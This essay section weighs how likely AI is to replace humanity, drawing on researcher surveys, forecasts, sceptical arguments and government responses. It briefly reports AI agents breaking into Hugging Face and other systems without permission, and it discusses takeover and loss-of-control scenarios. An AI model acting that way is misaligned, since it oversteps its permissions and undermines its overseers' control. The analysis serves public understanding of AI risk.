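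## How likely is replacement, and who doubts it?

How much the ethics of replacement matters in practice depends on how likely replacement is, and nobody has a reliable estimate. Published figures for an AI catastrophe this century range from about one in a million to near certainty. Most of them don't estimate the chance of replacement, because survey respondents were asked about disasters in general, not about whether other intelligent beings would carry on without us.

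### What AI researchers said in 2023

The most cited survey is Grace, Stewart and colleagues' *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). In autumn 2023 they contacted researchers who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 of them (15 per cent) took part. Nearly all participants answered one of three questions about extinction.

| Probability that | Answers | Median | Mean |
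|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The means are higher than the medians because a minority gave very high figures.

The figure in the second row should not be higher than the one in the first. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause such an outcome, so it can't be more likely than all the ways combined. Different people answered the two questions, but the questions were assigned at random, so the wording probably explains the difference. A question that mentions losing control brings a particular story to mind, and people tend to find a story more believable than a bare outcome.

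All three questions combine extinction with disempowerment. A researcher who expected people to live comfortably under machine rule and another who expected everyone to die could both have answered 30 per cent. Neither had to say whether the machines would outlast us. The "extinction doctrine" that Amadori and colleagues describe also combines the two outcomes.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the survey after reading the questions. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". If many other sceptics declined for the same reason, the results overstate how worried researchers were.

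The researchers also badly underestimated AI at mathematics. They thought it would take 27 years for AI to have an even chance of solving long-standing problems such as the Millennium Prize problems. Three years later, in November 2026, AI helped prove one of them, the Riemann hypothesis. People who misjudged the speed of AI by decades may have misjudged its dangers too, though this doesn't show that their figures for extinction were too low.

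### Forecasts from 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", who have excellent records in forecasting tournaments. In May and June 2026 it asked them how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe in which more than a tenth of the people alive died within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' median answers for two scenarios: a slow one in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and a rapid one in which it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical work.

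| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

This definition is much too broad to measure replacement, since a catastrophe could meet it and leave seven billion people alive. It is also too narrow, because if people gradually stopped having children and left the world to machines, as Shiller proposes, humanity would disappear without any such catastrophe.

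The results also depend heavily on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked the audience at a Harvard event a question very similar to the first one in Grace and colleagues' survey. The median answer was about 50 per cent, ten times the researchers' figure. In February 2026, 59 people prominent in work on existential risk gave a median of 25 per cent for extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. People who think AI is harmless seldom attend such events or work on existential risk.

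One of those 59 put extinction alone below 10 per cent. Another would not count it as disempowerment if people deliberately handed control to a successor species that kept many human values. So even some of the people most worried about AI exclude from their estimates the outcome that many AI successionists hope for.

Huxiu reported in September 2026 that Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance that AI will cause human extinction within ten years at more than 10 per cent. That estimate doesn't include disempowerment, and it is one person's judgement.

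Forecasters still disagree enormously after discussing the question at length. Hadshar describes a 2022 tournament in which 169 forecasters debated existential risks over several months. Excluding the few who answered zero, 90 per cent of the estimates for human extinction from AI by 2100 lay between about one in a million and 37 per cent. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a smaller project with 22 participants. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptics put it at 0.12 per cent.

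### Four steps to replacement

Replacement by machines would normally require four steps: AI surpasses people at nearly everything, people permanently lose control of it, humans die out, and the machines keep going without them. For each of three imaginary people, the table multiplies the probabilities they might give these steps. Each probability is for a step happening if the earlier ones have.

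| Step | Sceptic | Moderate | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI by 2100 | 50% | 80% | 95% |
| People lose control | 5% | 30% | 90% |
| Humans die out | 10% | 25% | 80% |
| Machines sustain themselves | 50% | 80% | 95% |
| Replacement | 0.1% | 4.8% | 65% |

The pessimist's result is about 500 times the sceptic's. They differ by less than a factor of two on the first and last steps, so most of the gap comes from the two middle steps. The moderate gives a 24 per cent chance of losing control, 6 per cent of extinction and 4.8 per cent of replacement. A newspaper could report any of these three figures as the moderate's estimate of "the risk from AI".

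Some evidence about the first step comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. In spring 2026, the median expert saw an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, which implies about a 40 per cent chance by then. The institute's definition of AGI covers only non-physical work, so it is less demanding than the table's.

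The third step is mostly guesswork. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks extinction would be only about 25 per cent likely even after an AI takeover. The economist Noah Smith compares humanity's prospects with those of Native Americans, who lost control of their future to European settlers but did not die out. The comparison is less informative about machines, because the settlers were human too and needed the same food and air.

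The steps are not independent, so multiplying their separate probabilities can give badly wrong answers. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy. If it is hard, people have a 60 per cent chance of losing control and, if they do, a 60 per cent chance of dying out. If it is easy, neither happens. Averaging each step first gives 30 per cent for both, and multiplying those averages puts the chance of extinction at 9 per cent. The correct figure is 18 per cent, which is half of the 36 per cent chance of extinction if alignment is hard.

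Other connections make replacement less likely. A frightening accident might persuade governments to act before anything worse happened, as some of the institute's forecasters expect. Machines that needed people to survive would also have a strong reason to keep them alive. Neither the table nor any of these surveys covers posthumans or a replacement that people chose for themselves.

### AI as a normal technology

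Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the best-known case against expecting AI to replace humans soon. In *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, they compare AI with electricity and the internet. They criticise both optimists and pessimists for treating AI as "akin to a separate species".

They mainly argue that an invention changes little until companies build products with it and organisations learn how to use them. Electric motors brought factories few gains for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first power station, because owners had to redesign their buildings around production lines. Adoption is even slower where mistakes can be fatal. One AI tool for detecting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had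 already prescribed antibiotics, which doesn't help find cases that doctors have missed.

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* responds well to Good's idea of an intelligence explosion. It points out that many limits on an AI's power are external to the AI, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. A machine that became twice as clever overnight, for example, would still have to wait for the results of a five-year drug trial.

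Progress in 2026 has weakened some of the argument. In 2025, AI's effect on real software engineering appeared modest to Narayanan and Kapoor. That view is hard to maintain now that Claude writes most of Anthropic's code. In May 2026 Derek Thompson quoted the AI researcher François Chollet as saying that AI "cannot operate without supervision". Two months later OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone telling them to, though this does not mean a company could safely let them run its accounts unsupervised.

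The point about jobs has held up better. Thompson noted that employment and wages were still rising even among radiologists, whose work once looked easy to automate. US unemployment also remained low.

Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the economy, replacement could still happen. They present their forecast as the median outcome and give no probabilities. Someone who thought AI had a 90 per cent chance of being a normal technology and a 10 per cent chance of replacing us would agree with them about the median. They also say they do not know what will follow the world they describe, in which AI is far more advanced than today's.

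Slow adoption also gives little protection against an AI that acts without permission. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, their follow-up of May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that attackers do not have to wait for organisations to adopt a technology. They were writing about human attackers, but the same is true of a rogue AI. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes both their view that advanced AI would spread slowly and their view that people could rely on controlling AI without aligning it.

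### What machines still need from people

A stronger sceptical argument is that computers depend on an enormous amount of human work. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and each machine has about 100,000 parts. Most of the very pure quartz that chipmakers need for melting silicon comes from one small town in North Carolina, where Hurricane Helene shut down the mines in September 2024. People also mine the copper, deliver the fuel and repair the power lines.

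Suppose everyone died tomorrow and a tenth of the world's working AI chips broke each year. About 35 per cent would still work after ten years and 12 per cent after 20, if they had electricity. But most power stations need people to run them, so the electricity probably wouldn't last long. An AI that killed everyone today would therefore very likely destroy itself too.

AI's progress in 2026 has hardly affected this argument. Its most impressive results have come in mathematics and software, where a computer can check the answer and the work isn't physical. The researchers surveyed in 2023 expected it to be 17 years before AI could wire a new house, and it still can't.

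But the argument is a stronger reason to doubt extinction than to doubt disempowerment. Farmers depended on horses for centuries without giving them control of the farm. An AI that controlled the economy could pay or force people to work in the mines until it had robots to do the work. So dependence on people would delay replacement, but only until someone automated the whole supply chain.

### Does the subject distract from present harms?

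Some critics think talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that AI is already doing. A University College London survey suggests that most researchers worry more about other things. Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that, of 3,718 responses to the open question "What worries you most about AI?", 10.6 per cent mentioned malicious use, 8.8 per cent misinformation and 7.1 per cent jobs. Only 3.4 per cent mentioned existential risk, and 1 per cent disempowerment.

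These results are compatible with those of Grace and colleagues, because the London survey shows what researchers think about most and gives no probabilities. A researcher could name misinformation as the biggest worry and still put the chance of extinction at 5 per cent.

The critics may be right that politicians have limited time and that dramatic risks draw attention away from duller ones. But present and speculative harms have become harder to separate. When AI agents break into a company's systems against their developer's wishes, they cause harm now and are also a small example of humans losing control of AI.

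### Why experts disagree

In *Why They Disagree*, first released in December 2025, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used AI models to analyse what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast had said about AI risk over eight years. The models broke each argument into its premises, then compared optimists with pessimists to find the disagreements that gave rise to the others. The two columns below would match if people disagreed equally often about every kind of claim.

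| Kind of claim about existential risk | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| What will happen | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| What is true now | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| What is good or bad | 16.6% | 11.1% |

The AI pioneer Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both think extinction would be unacceptable. They disagree mainly about whether safety measures can keep pace with AI and whether people could recover from a failure. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually, with good AI systems blocking bad ones much as a spam filter blocks junk mail. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, because a single failure in a hundred years could leave people no chance to recover.

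Evidence can in principle settle disagreements like these, but the best evidence about whether people can recover from losing control would come from losing it. The study also covers only guests on a single podcast, and the models had to infer many value judgements that speakers had not stated. A debate between LeCun and an AI successionist would probably be much more about values, since the successionist might think the outcome was good.

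### How governments and AI companies are responding

Governments have begun to treat loss of control as a real possibility, even though experts have not agreed on how likely it is. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned that AI might soon start improving itself without human direction (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*). Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of risks and incidents.

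That same month Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay called *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Neither the speech nor the essay is binding, but they suggest that Britain and China could start negotiations from a shared worry.

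According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the United States ordered the suspension of foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, on 12 June 2026. The institute's experts put the chance at 50% that the US, Britain or the EU would restrict the initial release of a model on safety grounds by 2030.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants more systematic rules. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and a government power to block risky training. Companies would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. A company that would otherwise produce a new generation every six months would then take eight or nine months, and so produce about seven generations in five years instead of ten. The delay would give people more time to find problems, which they would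 still have to solve.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg*. He meant that the leading companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. The suspicion is reasonable, because a large company can afford assessments that might ruin a small one. It is a reason to write the rules carefully and exempt small developers, but it does not affect whether the danger is real.

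Kapoor and Narayanan object to strict controls for a different reason. They think restricting the best models gains only a few months, because models that anyone can download soon match them. They would rather make society harder to damage, for example by helping hospitals fix insecure software and by screening orders for synthetic DNA. Such defences would help against criminals and make a sudden AI takeover harder, but they would do much less to stop people from gradually handing over control.
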